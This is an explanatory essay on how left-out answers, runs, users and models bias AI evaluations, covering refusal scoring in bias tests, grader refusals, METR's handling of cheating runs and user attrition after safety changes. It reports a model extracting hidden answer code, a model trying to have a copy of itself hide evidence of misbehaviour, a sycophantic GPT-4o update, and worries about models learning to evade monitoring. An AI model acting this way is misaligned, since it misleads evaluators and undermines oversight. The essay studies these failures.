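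The contest also encouraged participants to stop if the images made them uncomfortable. This is the right policy, but the people most disturbed by a particular kind of image may leave first, so the contest may receive fewer reports of it.

Readers need to know how much effort went into finding a list of flaws in order to interpret it. In a pilot evaluation by the US standards agency NIST (2025), red-team testers fill in a questionnaire after the task about how many attacks they tried, how many succeeded and how much effort it took. Someone who quits partway through may never fill it in. The 2024 DEF CON event recorded every prompt and response, including those from people who left early.

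## Model tests: answers and runs that are left out

Answers can go missing from tests of AI models, as they can from studies of people. A model may refuse a question or answer in a form that the scoring software can't read. Researchers may discard a run because a server crashed or because the model cheated. When a second AI model grades the answers, it may decline to give a grade. In each case someone has to decide whether to count the item as a pass, count it as a failure or leave it out.

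Coverage is the share of test items for which a model's answer was scored. When coverage is low, the result describes only the items that remain, which may be the easy ones.

### Three failure rates from one test

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 1,000 prompts to see how often it writes something biased. The model answers 600 and refuses 400, so coverage is 60%. Thirty of the answers are biased.

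| How refusals count | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 30 / 600 | 5% |
| As safe | 30 / 1,000 | 3% |
| As failures | (30 + 400) / 1,000 | 43% |

The 5% figure covers only the answers the model gives, so it suits a question about the model's wording. The 3% figure is right when the model should refuse, for example if the prompts ask for racist jokes, or when the evaluator only wants to know how many biased texts these prompts would produce. The 43% figure is right when every prompt is a reasonable request, because someone who asks for help with a housing application gets nothing from a refusal.

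Many tests mix the two kinds of prompt. If 300 of the refused prompts asked for abuse and 100 were ordinary requests, the failure rate is (30 + 100) / 1,000, or 13%. The evaluator has to label each prompt before the test to calculate this rate.

None of these figures shows how biased the model would be if it answered everything. If it refuses mainly when it would have given a biased answer, 5% is too low. Given the data, the rate could be anywhere from 3% to 43% (the worst-case bounds).

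The choice can also reverse a ranking. A second model that answers all 1,000 prompts and writes 45 biased answers has a failure rate of 4.5% whatever the rule. It ranks above the first model if refusals are left out and below it if refusals count as safe.

Evaluators can avoid much of this by publishing the parts separately. *LOGIC* (2026), a test of how well models trace the effects of design changes in aircraft electrical systems, has 144 scenarios that a model should answer and 24 where it should abstain. It reports coverage, needless abstentions and invalid outputs as three numbers. In the 24, only an explicit abstention counts as correct, so a model gets no credit for caution when its output is garbled. *Composition Collapse* (2026), a test of factual reasoning, marks unreadable answers as wrong. That makes little difference there, because at least 99% of answers in its main format were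 readable.

### Two answers out of sixty

Sometimes refusals are the unequal treatment that an evaluator is looking for. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) examined the common practice of removing refusals before measuring bias in *Refusal Is Not Scored*. They tested three small models, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

The prompts described an American or a North Korean with a current or past mental health condition. One set covered attitudes, such as how the model would feel about renting this person a room. The other covered what action to take, such as in decisions about housing assistance or the allocation of tasks at work. Each set had 60 prompts in two wordings, and the three models gave 360 responses in total.

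Gemma and Mistral refused nothing. All 154 confirmed refusals came from Llama.

| Llama's responses | About Americans | About North Koreans | Ratio of refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude questions refused | 20 of 60 (33%) | 43 of 60 (72%) | 2.15 |
| Attitude answers left to score | 40 | 17 | |
| Action questions refused | 33 of 60 (55%) | 58 of 60 (97%) | 1.76 |
| Action answers left to score | 27 | 2 | |

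The confidence intervals for both ratios are well above 1 (1.52 to 3.31 for attitudes and 1.51 to 2.07 for actions). Yet an audit that discards refusals would judge Llama's treatment of North Koreans on the action questions from only two answers. If it pooled the three models, it would combine those two with 120 answers from Gemma and Mistral, and Llama's behaviour would have almost no effect on the result.

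With refusals discarded, several scoring methods still showed more bias against North Koreans in the remaining attitude answers, but they did not capture the difference in who got an answer.

Kashif and colleagues then put the refusals back and scored all the responses with seven methods: two lists of biased or hateful words, a classifier trained on toxic comments, and four AI judges. Three methods flagged either nearly everything or nothing. The table shows the other four. A ratio above 1 means that responses about North Koreans had a higher bias score.

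| Scoring method | Attitudes, answers only | Attitudes, with refusals | Actions, answers only | Actions, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon (word list) | 2.16 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| HurtLex (word list) | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| Llama as judge | 2.38 | 2.03 | 6.19 | 4.88 |
| Mistral as judge | 4.96 | 3.78 | none flagged | none flagged |

With one exception, adding the refusals made the treatment of North Koreans look less biased. A polite refusal contains no biased words, so these methods usually score it as clean, and the group that Llama refused more often gets more clean scores. For example, suppose a judge flags 10 of Llama's 40 attitude answers about Americans (25%) and 10 of its 17 about North Koreans (59%). If the refusals are then counted as clean, both groups have 10 flags in 60 responses (17%).

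HurtLex is the exception by accident, because the software splits "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on the list of hurtful words. When Kashif and colleagues removed that entry, the ratios with refusals fell to 0.77 and 0.97.

A better judge wouldn't solve the problem, because a judge evaluates one response at a time and can't detect which group the model refuses more often. The Llama judge flagged 17 of the 154 refusals, and in ten of those it described the refusal itself as unequal service, but it applied the same reasoning to refusals about Americans. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the bias found in the answers. They also recommend recording answers that open with a disclaimer as a third category, since disclaimers can also be more common for one group. In the attitude data, 28 of 160 scored responses about Americans began with a reminder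 that the model is an AI, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans.

Even counting refusals is error-prone. The original filter searched for "can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed 20 refusals about North Koreans in which the apostrophe was curly. Without the correction, the ratio on action questions would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

The experiment shows that filtering can hide unequal treatment, but not how often it does. The refusals come from one small model answering prompts designed to provoke bias. Llama may also have reacted to something other than nationality, such as the sanctions on North Korea. Half of the action prompts asked about declining to help. Refusing one of those may be good behaviour, but the published rates combine them with the other half.

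### Refusals as safe behaviour

Contreras (2026), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, counted refusals as safe. In mid-2025 he sent 250 prompts to each of 20 models to see whether they would break one of ten written policies, such as a ban on helping with fraud. Of the 5,000 responses, 85 were refusals to respond. Most of the prompts tried to draw out something harmful, so treating a refusal as a pass makes sense.

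Leaving out the 85 refusals would have lowered the mean safety score of 73.2% by only about half a point. The effect on one model could be much larger. If all 85 had come from a single model, as all the refusals did in Kashif and colleagues' experiment, they would have made up a third of its responses.

For some of the policies, a refusal isn't clearly a pass. The self-harm policy requires the model to respond with supportive language when the subject comes up. A model that returns nothing to someone asking about self-harm has avoided giving dangerous advice, but it hasn't met that requirement.

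Contreras excluded far more responses after a second AI system checked whether the grader had applied each policy consistently. He removed the 24 prompts where it hadn't, along with all 480 responses to them. Five of the removed prompts came from the 25 on unqualified professional advice, including one from a user who had found a lump and asked for a diagnosis. None came from the policies on illegal activities and malicious use. Every model lost the same 24 prompts, so the comparison between models stays fair. But the remaining prompts have clearer answers, so the scores are weaker evidence of how models handle borderline requests.

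### A manager that doesn't decide

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025), in *MANAGERBENCH*, took the opposite approach and counted a missing answer as an error. Their test puts a model in charge of something like a farm or a building site and offers two options. The first meets the business goal but harms people, and the second is safe but performs worse. In a control set, the first option harms only cheap objects such as furniture, so a sensible manager should choose it. Simhi and colleagues count not choosing as a failure because a safe option is always available.

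Seven of the eight model configurations gave no clear choice in fewer than 5% of responses. The eighth, Gemini 2.5 Pro with its reasoning limited to 128 tokens (short pieces of text), gave no clear choice in 44.51% of cases, compared with 0.20% without that limit.

Simhi and colleagues warn readers to treat this configuration's results with caution, but they still cite its lower scores as a sign that more reasoning can help a model with ethical dilemmas. The table shows the share of cases in which the model avoided harming people, recalculated on the assumption that missing answers were equally common in both sets of scenarios.

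| How missing answers count | Limited reasoning | Unlimited reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| As errors (published result) | 34% | 56% |
| Left out | 62% | 56% |
| As harm avoided | 79% | 56% |

Among the cases it decided, the limited version did slightly better than the unlimited one. The same is true of the control set, where counting only decided cases raises the limited version's score from 48% to 87%, against 85% for the unlimited version. So the whole apparent benefit of extra reasoning may come from deciding more cases. It is also possible that the limited version decided only the easier cases and would have done badly on the rest.

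The missing answers were probably not moral refusals, because Simhi and colleagues searched this configuration's responses for phrases such as "cannot choose" and found none. The published 34% is a fair figure for a company that needs decisions, since a model that gives no answer nearly half the time is no use as a manager. It is a poor measure of how much harm the model would do, because the model did not choose the harmful option when it gave no answer.

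### The grader refuses

An answer can also go missing after the model has given it. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) compares a small Brazilian Portuguese model with several others, using Anthropic's Claude to grade answers from 1 to 10. The safety category had six prompts, and Claude refused to grade two of them, whatever the model under test had written. The system returned each refusal as a normal reply rather than an error, so the software averaged the other four scores and nobody noticed. Menezes and colleagues searched their records and found the same gap in all eight earlier sets of results.

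The same two prompts went ungraded for every model, so the models were still compared on identical questions. But only four graded items were left, and the two missing grades could reverse the ranking. The Manacá model averaged 9.00 on those four and its closest rival 9.75. Depending on the missing grades, the six-item average could be anywhere from 6.3 to 9.3 for Manacá and from 6.8 to 9.8 for the rival. The reports now give the number of graded items beside each score and count the grader's refusals.

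Missing results can also be concentrated in one model. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests AI agents on translating advanced mathematics into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and compares each agent's verdict on its own work with an independent check. The two agreed in 2,959 of 2,969 cases, or 99.7%. Another 100 runs had no final verdict, and the benchmark rightly reports them separately. Counting them as inaccurate would lower agreement to 96.4%. Each of the nine models should have 341 runs, but Claude Fable 5 has only 243 with a verdict, so 98 of the 100 missing verdicts appear to be from this model (although its row in the results lists none). Its perfect accuracy is therefore based on 71% of its runs.

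*Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of how to train models to refuse the right things, had a similar problem, with more than 100 files of refusal scores missing for each of three tests of harmful requests. The study shows the affected results only where scores exist, which is honest, but the missing runs may have gone differently.

### Declining to guess

In tests of factual knowledge, a model that says it doesn't know may be behaving well. Counting this as an error rewards guessing, while leaving it out rewards a model that answers only when the question is easy. Some benchmarks therefore report accuracy both on all questions and on those that the model attempted. The two are linked:

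**accuracy on all questions = share attempted × accuracy on attempted questions**

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions they must answer from memory, and reports accuracy on all questions and on attempted questions. OpenAI's o3 got 57.1% of all questions right and GPT-5 got 55.8%, a gap within the margin of error. GPT-5 was more accurate on the questions it attempted, so it must have attempted fewer than o3.

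*FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) gives enough detail to work out both figures for short questions about niche subjects.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Right among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.0% | 22.4% | 2.6% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 71.8% | 20.5% | 7.7% | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 68.6% | 16.7% | 14.7% | 80.4% |

The last column exactly reverses the order from best to worst. These differences are small compared with how much the scores varied between runs, so they don't establish which model knows more. Still, the table shows that with reasoning turned on, Claude made fewer mistakes but also gave fewer right answers. That trade might suit someone checking the dose of a medicine, but it would not suit someone doing a pub quiz.

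This trade-off can be much steeper. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) is a multiple-choice test of Arctic science in which half the questions have no right option, and the model should abstain on those. ChatGPT Astra had the highest accuracy, both overall (54%) and when it picked an option. But it also abstained on 63% of the questions that had a right option. The published rates imply that it answered about 34% of those questions correctly, whereas ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, which hardly ever abstained, answered about 58% correctly. Astra leads the overall ranking because it abstained on most of the questions with no right option. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* says that readers need both accuracy and abstention rates.

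### Cheating runs

Sometimes a model answers, but the evaluator doesn't trust how it got the answer. METR (2026) had this problem when measuring the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

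| How cheating runs count | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR's standard practice is to count a cheating run as a failure, which amounts to assuming that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. Nobody knows whether that is true. Counting the run as a success gives the model the same credit for finding the answer key as for doing the work. Leaving the run out also requires an assumption, that the model would have done about as well on the tasks where it cheated as on others of similar length. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

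METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This was sensible, because the standard rule gives the lowest estimate, and an evaluator worried about dangerous abilities should be most concerned about underestimating them.

Runs also fail because the infrastructure breaks. METR makes six attempts at each task and often has to restart some for this reason, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Restarting a run is better than dropping it, because long tasks have more time to go wrong and would be dropped more often than short ones. The equivalent for a cheating run would be to close the loophole and let the model try again, though it may find another.

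### People who didn't finish the task

A time horizon also depends on how long each task takes a person, and METR's figures for that leave out people who failed. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, skilled professionals made 558 attempts at the longer tasks and 286 of them succeeded. For most tasks, the official length is the geometric mean of the successful times only. (The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product.)

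Suppose four people try a task. One finishes in 2 hours and another in 8, so the official length is the geometric mean of those times, 4 hours. The other two give up after 10 hours each. If they would have finished eventually, they needed more than 10 hours, and the geometric mean for all four is at least 6.3 hours. A model that succeeds at this task half the time would get credit for a 4-hour task, even though the task is harder than that. Leaving out failed human attempts therefore makes AI look less capable than it is.

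One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), accepts that using failed attempts in this way would increase the measured task lengths. He says METR left them out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. An attempt abandoned because of a scheduling conflict gives little information about the task's difficulty beyond the hours already spent. Survival analysis could use those hours, but it would have the same problem here as with the red-team testers who quit.

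The people METR hires know little about the software beforehand, so they probably take longer than an expert who works with it every day. This would bias the results in the opposite direction, so the two errors may partly cancel out, but nobody has measured by how much.

If METR underestimated the length of every task by the same proportion, its estimate of how fast AI is improving would not change. But people succeeded in 95% of attempts at tasks lasting seconds and only 51% of attempts at the longer ones, so the error is probably larger for long tasks. That would understate the newest models' abilities most and make progress look slower than it is. The METR author thinks the effect on the trend is small because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. He is less sure about the acceleration in 2025, since the lengths of most of the longest tasks were estimated without any human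 attempts.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* also objects that people who fail drop out of the calculation, whereas a model's failures count against it. METR usually reports the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time, whether or not people succeed that often. On a task where only half of the professionals succeed, a model with a 50% success rate has matched them. The objection seems right if the aim is to compare models with people, but a company deciding whether to rely on a model may care more about its 50% success rate than about how many contractors also failed.

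### The models that pass

Whole models can be missing too. If a developer releases only the models that pass a test, the released models are a retained sample selected by that test.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models, of which 100 have a hidden flaw. A test rejects 80% of the flawed models and 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flawed | Sound | Total | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
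| Rejected | 80 | 90 | 170 | 47% |
| Passed | 20 | 810 | 830 | 2.4% |

A model that passed the test is about a quarter as likely to be flawed as one picked from the original thousand, but the test missed all 20 flawed models that remain. If it missed them because its questions can't reveal their flaws, running it again on the 830 will find none of them, and passing twice is no better evidence than passing once. If it missed them by chance, a second run would catch about 16 of the 20. Many tests of AI models are closer to the first case, because a flaw that appears only in a certain situation will stay hidden from any test that doesn't create that situation.

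The developer also has to decide what to do with the 170 models that failed. It could discard them and train new ones in the same way. However often it does this, a model that passes has the same 2.4% chance of being flawed. Or it could retrain the failed models until they pass, which takes less compute but can teach a model to pass without removing the flaw.

Suppose retraining fixes 40 of the 80 flawed models, teaches another 20 to hide the flaw, and fails with the last 20. If the 90 sound models that failed the test also pass after retraining, 980 models have passed and 40 of them (4.1%) are flawed. The developer has 150 more models to use than if it had discarded the ones that failed, but each model that passed is more likely to be flawed. To match the flaw rate from discarding, retraining could leave a hidden flaw in no more than three of the newly passed models.

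Retraining can work. Before safety training, Menezes and colleagues' model refused about 1% to 3% of harmful requests. Afterwards, it refused 97% of 218 harmful requests that were not in its training data. Testing on new requests matters because, in one of their earlier attempts, the model scored almost perfectly on the training measure but refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

Several evaluators worry that developers will train models on the tests. Simhi and colleagues ask developers not to train on their scenarios, because a high score afterwards could give "a false sense of security". Contreras has kept most of his prompts private for the same reason.

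A model that can recognise a test raises a harder problem. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR warned that it might become *more* concerned if later models misbehave much less, since further training could have taught them to avoid detection. OpenAI had reported cases in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR praised OpenAI for not training the model on its written reasoning, because that would put pressure on the model to hide its intentions there. METR believes an ordinary test before release cannot settle whether a model has improved or only become better at evading monitoring, because answering that question requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

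## Deployed products: learning from the users who remain

Companies keep changing AI products after release, partly on the basis of what current users do and which answers they rate highly. A programmer who switches off approval prompts at least goes on using the agent, but someone who gives up on a product altogether has no influence on the next version. The loss can feed on itself:

1. The product works badly for some of its users.
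2. Those users leave faster than the rest.
3. Later error rates, ratings and training data come mostly from people the product already suited.
4. The company adjusts the next version to fit that data, so it suits the stayers better and may suit the others worse.

A safeguard can start this loop as easily as a fault can. If a filter wrongly blocks ordinary requests from one group more often than from others, perhaps because it misreads their dialect, that group will tend to leave sooner, and the filter's measured false alarm rate will fall.

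### An error rate that falls by itself

Suppose 1,000 people use a product equally often. It gets 10% of requests wrong for 800 of them and 30% for the other 200. Each month, 95% of the first group and 85% of the second stay. No new users join, and the company doesn't change the product.

| | Well-served users | Badly served users | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 800 | 200 | 14.0% |
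| After 6 months | 588 | 75 | 12.3% |
| After 12 months | 432 | 28 | 11.2% |

The error rate has fallen by a fifth, although the product makes exactly as many mistakes for each person as before.

A company that had lost more than half its users would probably investigate, but new users can hide the loss. If 80 well-served and 20 badly served people join every month, the company sees its number of users grow towards 1,733 and its error rate fall to about 11.5%.

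Losing users can also change which updates the company releases. Suppose an update would lower the error rate by one point for the well-served group and raise it by five points for the other. At the start, this update would raise the average error by 0.2 points, so the company would reject it. After a year without new users, it would lower the average by about 0.6 points, so the company would release it. Measured error would then be 10.6%, but error for the original thousand users would be 14.2%, slightly higher than at launch.

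### What the theory proves

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, show that repeated retraining can make a fair product unfair. In their model, the size of each group changes like this:

**users next round = current users × share who stay + new users**

The share of a group's users who stay falls as the model's error on that group rises. In each round, the company picks the model with the lowest average error across its current users, without knowing who belongs to which group.

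One of their examples is a product that outputs a single number. Half the users want −1 and half want 1, and their dissatisfaction is the squared distance between what they want and what they get. With equal groups the best output is 0, which leaves both equally dissatisfied. If one group is 1% above its balanced size and the other 1% below, the output shifts slightly towards the larger group, and more of the smaller group leave. Under the retention rule in the example, the imbalance grows to about 1.1% in the next round, and it keeps growing until the output fits one group perfectly.

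Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this instability arises when improving the product for one group makes it sufficiently worse for another and users are sufficiently sensitive to errors. This condition doesn't hold if one model can serve everyone well. A large chatbot may often be closer to that case than the simple models in the paper, because it can respond differently to different people.

As a remedy, the paper also proposes giving extra weight in training to whichever users have the highest losses. In a simulation where ordinary retraining eventually failed one of two initially equal groups, this kept accuracy at about 80%. But the method needs some members of the badly served group to remain or keep arriving, and it also gives extra weight to junk data, which tends to have high losses.

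Hashimoto and colleagues then tested the remedy on a system that suggests the next word as people type. They paid online workers to copy out ten tweets, written in either African-American English or Standard American English, and collected 1,000 sets of feedback. They estimated that the remedy would raise retention for African-American English from 70% to 85%. However, they measured retention with a yes-or-no question about whether workers would keep using the system, so the test did not observe anyone leaving a product. The workers also may not have spoken the dialect they were copying, and the later rounds were simulations.

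Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) prove in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* that this drift can continue in one direction. They assume that when a group's share of users grows, the retrained model treats that group better and the other group worse, and that people stay or leave accordingly. This assumption holds, for example, when the company minimises average error, errors drive people away, and every shift in the mix of users changes the error for both groups. If both groups start out growing in proportion to their new arrivals, the group that is more likely to stay at first gains share in every later round, and the gap between the two retention rates keeps widening.

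Some common fairness rules don't prevent the drift. A lender that approves the same share of applicants from each group, for instance, may still have a higher error rate for one group than another. If people leave because of errors, equalising the error rates keeps each group's share of users steady. But a company could equalise them by making the product worse for the majority, so a steady share doesn't prove that anyone is well served.

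Zhang and colleagues also give the long-run ratio of the groups' sizes, which is the ratio of their arrivals multiplied by the inverse ratio of their leaving rates. In the earlier example, four times as many well-served users join each month and badly served users are three times as likely to leave, so the well-served group ends up 12 times as large. The smaller group does not vanish as long as new members arrive and some of the larger group leave too.

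Like Hashimoto and colleagues, they model departures rather than observe them. Their test on real data used a standard set of income records that includes no departures, so they simulated those. The proofs show that the loop follows from certain assumptions about users, but testing those assumptions requires records from a real product.

### If there is somewhere else to go

In both of these models, people who leave disappear. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, let them move to a competitor. Users shift towards whichever service makes fewer errors for them, while each service retrains to reduce errors for its current users. Under these rules, the average error across all users and services never rises. Each group usually ends up using a single service that has adapted to it.

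Users can then be better off leaving, as the 200 badly served users in the earlier example would be if they moved to a product that suited them. The first company's falling error rate would still misrepresent its own product.

The proof guarantees only that the market reaches a point where small changes don't help, which can be far from the best outcome. To adapt an example from the paper, suppose three groups want settings of 0, 1 and 5, respectively, and make up 45%, 45% and 10% of users. With two services, the best arrangement sets one at 0.5 for the two large groups and the other at 5 for the small group. But the market can get stuck with one service at 0 for the first group and the other at about 1.7 for the other two. No group gains by switching, yet the average squared error is nearly six times as large.

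More services tend to help. Dean and colleagues simulated 50 groups and repeatedly split one service into two. The average error fell as the number of services grew, although some groups ended up worse off than before.

The result also assumes that people can tell which service is better for them, and it counts a service as better if it gives them what they want. That standard is reasonable for speech recognition but may be wrong for a safeguard, because a user who leaves for a chatbot that will encourage a delusion gets what they want and may come to more harm.

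### Thumbs up

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because a small trial with real users had gone well. It began withdrawing the update within days.

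Ratings can miss both users who left and users who stayed but never rated anything. Suppose 1,000 people try a flattering chatbot, and 300 like it while 700 find it mildly annoying. A fifth of those who like it press thumbs-up, and 2% of the others press thumbs-down. That gives 60 positive ratings and 14 negative ones, so 81% of ratings are positive even though 70% of users find the chatbot annoying and nobody has left. If 200 of the annoyed users then leave, the share of positive ratings rises to 86%.

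In this example, users who stay silent distort the results far more than users who leave. Surveying a random sample of current users would correct for the silence but not for the departures. After the 200 had left, even a perfect survey of the remaining users would show that 37.5% like the chatbot, compared with 30% of everyone who tried it.

OpenAI's account doesn't say how many users rated answers or how many left, so the GPT-4o episode is not good evidence of attrition bias. Flattering answers might have scored higher even if every user had rated every answer, because many people enjoy flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

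The company also measured whether people came back each day, and such a rate counts leavers against a version if it covers everyone who received it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that people in the trial were more likely to return daily to the flattering version. The measure still favoured the wrong version, because whether people come back is a poor guide to whether a chatbot is good for them. A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, when someone stops using a chatbot, it does not necessarily mean that the chatbot served them badly.

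After the episode, OpenAI planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should reduce the influence of users' brief pleasure in being flattered, but it could increase attrition bias, since only people who keep using the product can report long-term satisfaction. The company also planned to let volunteers test some updates before release. Volunteers may notice problems that ratings miss, but few people who have already lost interest in the product are likely to volunteer.

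### A safer model that some users disliked

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. It updated GPT-5 that October, and OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports how much less often the updated model gave undesired responses. The middle column of the table below is derived from its test scores.

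| Subject | Real conversations, compared with earlier GPT-5 | Fixed test, compared with earlier GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% fewer | 89% fewer | 39% fewer |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% fewer | 61% fewer | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% fewer | 94% fewer | 42% fewer |

Attrition could distort the figures for real conversations. If the people who had the most difficult conversations disliked the new model and left, the remaining conversations would be easier to handle well. But tests on a fixed set of conversations, which departing users can't affect, also show large improvements, so attrition is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

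Attrition matters more for OpenAI's estimates of how many users are at risk. OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of users active in a given week. If many of the most attached users had left after GPT-4o stopped being the default, that figure would understate how common attachment had been.

Some users complained that the new model was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. By then OpenAI was also letting customers choose a friendlier personality. The memo shows how a safeguard's unpopularity can put pressure on a company to loosen it, but it doesn't measure how many people left.

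The same problem arose when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o completely in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported the company's figure that 0.1% of users still chose the model every day, and put this at about 100,000 people. The number depends heavily on the base, since 0.1% of the 800 million weekly users that Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention would be 800,000. Both numbers describe people who had stayed with ChatGPT and kept choosing GPT-4o, so they don't measure how many had already gone elsewhere or how many left once the model was gone.

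Age limits raise a similar difficulty. Character.AI, whose users talk with AI characters, introduced parental tools, time reminders and limits on romantic conversations for teenagers. Dataconomy (2025) reports a noticeable decline in under-18 use after these measures. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that about 10% of the company's roughly 20 million monthly users were under 18, a share its chief executive said had been falling.

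These figures do not show what happened to the teenagers who left. They may have stopped talking to AI characters, moved to an app with fewer safeguards or given a false age. The share could also have fallen without any teenagers leaving. For example, if the number of teenagers had stayed at 2 million while the number of adults rose from 10 million to 18 million, teenagers would have gone from 17% of users to 10%.

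Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI would then go further, ending open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November 2025 and introducing age checks. If the checks work, harm to under-18s from such chats on Character.AI will fall to almost nothing. That would be true whether they stopped using chatbots or signed up with a competitor, so the company's own records can't show whether the safeguard protected them or moved them to another service.

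### Where the Reddit users went

Researchers have followed some of the people who left in an older case, which concerns hateful forums on the discussion site Reddit. In 2015 Reddit banned several forums, including one for mocking fat people and one for racist abuse. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can’t Stay Here*, compared members of these two forums with similar users of forums that stayed open. Among members who remained on Reddit, the use of hate words fell by 91% for the first forum and 81% for the second, relative to the comparison users. (A longer, less precise list of words gave 82% and 59%.)

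The ban also drove people away.

| | Members | Stopped posting | Deleted account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat-shaming forum | 22,211 | 21.2% | 12.0% |
| Comparison users | 22,211 | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| Racist forum | 3,347 | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Comparison users | 3,347 | 15.7% | 13.4% |

Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the comparison users who stayed would also have stayed if Reddit had banned their forums. That is doubtful. Judging by the table's figures for the fat-shaming forum, about 12% of the comparison users who kept posting would have stopped after a ban, so the users who stayed in the two groups are not quite alike.

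Departures alone can't plausibly account for such a large fall, though. Even if there was no overlap between the people who stopped posting and those who deleted their accounts, they would have had to use hate words about 30 times as often as the stayers. Much of the fall more likely happened because the stayers had posted most of their abuse in the banned forums. Their use of hate words did not change significantly in the other forums where they became more active.

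The ban therefore worked for Reddit, as Chandrasekharan and colleagues conclude. But they also found that 1,536 usernames from the fat-shaming forum appeared on Voat, a rival site where members had regrouped. They judged that Reddit had made these users "someone else's problem". In the BBC's *Reddit troll ban helped cut hateful speech*, social media expert Whitney Phillips warned that studies of a single platform can create "a sense of false security".

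In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020), Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues followed two other communities to the websites they set up after Reddit acted against them. One supported Donald Trump, and the other was for "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. Just after the moves, daily posts were 55% below their earlier average in the Trump community and 73% below in the incel community. Posts on the Trump site climbed again from late May 2020, which the researchers link to the protests over the killing of George Floyd.

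Posts per user rose after the move to the Trump site because of a selection effect, in which occasional posters stayed behind. Users of the site averaged 73 posts in the 120 days after the move, compared with 37 on Reddit in the 120 days before. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found 8,651 people with the same username on both sites, who had averaged 127 posts on Reddit. The typical member of this group posted about 43% less after moving.

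The proportion of these people's posts that software rated as highly toxic rose by about a third after the move, so selection can't be the whole explanation. That estimate covers only users with at least one toxic post both before and after the move, which leaves out anyone who stopped posting toxic messages. The incel community showed no significant change in toxicity.

These findings change how to read the earlier study. Suppose a banned forum has 100 members. The 80 who will stay on Reddit each write 5 hateful posts a month, and the 20 who will leave each write 30. After the ban, the stayers cut their hateful posts by 90%. The leavers, like the matched Trump supporters, post 43% less, but the hateful share of their posts rises by a third.

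| Hateful posts per month | By stayers | By leavers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| After, on Reddit only | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| After, on both sites | 40 | about 455 | about 495 |

Reddit's own records would show a fall of 96%, while the fall across both sites would be about half. This is only an illustration, since it combines results from different communities and uses an invented number of posts per person. It also leaves out the audience. A hateful post on a small website may reach fewer people than one on Reddit, and both new sites attracted fewer newcomers than the old forums had. But the people who do read the post may be more receptive.

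Researchers could follow these users because their posts were public and many had kept their usernames. Chatbot conversations are private, so finding out what happened to someone who left ChatGPT for a competitor would usually require that person's help or data from both companies.

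## How the bias can be detected and bounded

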